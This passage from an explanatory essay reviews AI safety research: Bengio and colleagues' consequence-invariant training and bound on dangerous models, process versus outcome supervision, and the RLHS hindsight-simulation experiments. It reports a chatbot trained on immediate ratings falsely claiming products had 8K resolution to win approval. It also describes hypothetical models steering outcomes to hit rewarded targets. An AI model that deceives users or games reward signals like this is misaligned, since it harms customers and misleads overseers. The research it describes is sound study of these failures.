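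Bengio and colleagues illustrate the principle with a marker that moves left or right along a line. Any published forecast between 25% and 75% for a step to the right comes true. A model could therefore steer the marker towards position 5, five steps right of the centre, by predicting that the marker will probably move right whenever it is left of that position. The formal version of consequence invariance requires forecasts on the two sides of the centre to be mirror images. If the model predicts a 70% chance of moving right at position 3, it must predict a 30% chance at position −3, which prevents it from steering consistently towards position 5. It could still steer the marker towards the centre, because that pattern is symmetrical. In practice, Bengio and colleagues require only the training procedure to be symmetrical, since a partly trained model will make uneven errors.

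They also prove a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous model. They assume that a guardrail withholds any answer that the model predicts would raise the risk of a chosen harm too much. A model is dangerous if the answers that get through still raise the odds of that harm by more than a set limit, compared with giving no answers at all. The bound is

$$P(\text{dangerous model})\le C\times R.$$

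$R$ is the largest share of dangerous models in any group when randomly initialized models are grouped by how well they fit the training objective. $C$ limits how much training can increase that share within a group. If at most one model in a billion is dangerous in any group and training increases the share at most a thousandfold, the probability of a dangerous model is at most one in a million.

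The main assumption is that training doesn't favor dangerous models over others that fit equally well. Bengio and colleagues argue that nothing in the training signal depends on consequences, so training doesn't directly push toward dangerous models. Once they assume a limit on $C$, the proof takes a few lines of algebra. They can't calculate $C$ or $R$ for a real system. Finding many dangerous models would disprove a claim that $R$ is small, but failing to find any would not prove it.

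They expect $R$ to be small because serious harm would usually require many coordinated errors. In their example, serious harm requires a guardrail to misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 users of a mental-health chatbot. If each error independently had a 1% chance, the probability of all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$. They present this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. Real errors could be far from independent, because one false belief about what upsets vulnerable people might lead a model to misjudge all 10,000 replies. The bound also doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes due to missing data or from people who misuse the model.

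Even with consequence-invariant training, a model's effects can eventually enter the data, since Bengio and colleagues would allow developers to add outcomes it has influenced to the records for a later version. The later version could account for that influence if the records include the forecasts. Otherwise, it might attribute a library's entire construction delay to the builders when a forecast had caused part of it.

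### Rewarding results or checking the steps

Using outcome data to reward a model's actions is more dangerous than using them to test its predictions about the past. A model can't change the dates when old buildings opened, but if it is rewarded when a building it planned opens on time, it might, for example, recommend a thinner roof or suggest that the council open the building before the inspection.

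In "Supervise Process, not Outcomes" (2022), Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun argued against rewarding results. They favoured systems that work through steps people can understand, with people supervising each step rather than only the result. A reviewer could then reject the thinner roof even if the library would still open on time. This approach can be used even when results take decades to arrive, and it gives a model fewer chances to find harmful ways of meeting a target.

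But a reviewer who approves a step is usually predicting that it will work, and the model can influence that prediction. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is a general weakness of training on human approval. If a model describes a thinner roof as a proven cost saving, the reviewer may expect a better result than the council will get. Rewarding approval then favours whatever makes people optimistic. A reviewer who judges in advance may also reject a good idea that experts don't yet understand, which is why Silver and Sutton prefer grounded rewards.

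Which approach is safer depends on what reviewers can check. They can easily spot an instruction to skip an inspection, but they may not know whether four spare weeks are enough for bad weather. Records of when past projects finished can improve their prediction without anyone rewarding the model for the result of its current plan.

### Judging advice after seeing the consequences

Liang and colleagues tested Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), in which a language model, called the world model, simulates what happens after a user follows a chatbot's advice. The evaluator rates the advice after seeing the simulated result. The simulation may be wrong, but it doesn't depend on how the chatbot described the product, so the chatbot can't improve the simulated result by overstating the product's merits.

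In the main experiment, a chatbot advised customers on three products whose features only the chatbot could see. A customer might need a television with 8K resolution. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that didn't meet the requirement scored −1. For a suitable product, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price the customer paid, so paying $1,250 when the cheapest cost $1,000 scored 0.8. Another language model played the customer and rated the advice, because collecting enough real feedback would have been difficult.

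Training on immediate ratings made a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights popular with its customers but harmful to them. On a scale from −1 to 1, its average rating was 0.97 and its customers' average score was −0.71. In one example, a chatbot trained this way claimed that two products had 8K resolution when none did. Training on hindsight ratings, given after the results were simulated, produced an average rating of 0.41 and an average customer score of 0.18. The customer score was still positive, at 0.12, when the chatbot's own model, rather than one ten times larger, simulated the results.

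Liang and colleagues then tested versions of Llama 3 with 200 people in 10 shopping scenarios. Participants rated the advice from 1 to 5, learned whether any product they had bought met the requirement, and rated the advice again. Buyers could then return the product, and a return counted as regret.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
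| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Customer's score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost the same, so a developer who looked only at them would have missed the large difference in what customers got. This is good evidence that immediate approval can reward bad advice and that showing evaluators the consequences can help. The improvement extended somewhat beyond shopping. On a set of tests for made-up information, average accuracy was 44% for the original model, 43% after training on immediate ratings, and 50% after hindsight training.

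Shopping is a favourable test because the important consequence is easy to simulate. The world model only has to check whether the television has 8K resolution. To judge advice about building a library, it would have to predict bad weather, late deliveries and how the contractor would respond to them. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their simple simulations will not be enough for complicated, long-term consequences.

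A world model trained mainly on what people write about buildings might wrongly simulate a library opening on schedule. The chatbot couldn't influence that mistake by describing its plan more persuasively, but training would still reward plans that work only because the simulation is too optimistic. Records of when buildings were finished could make the simulation more realistic. But an evaluator would still approve a plan with a thinner roof if they saw the library open on time and didn't see the roof leak three years later.
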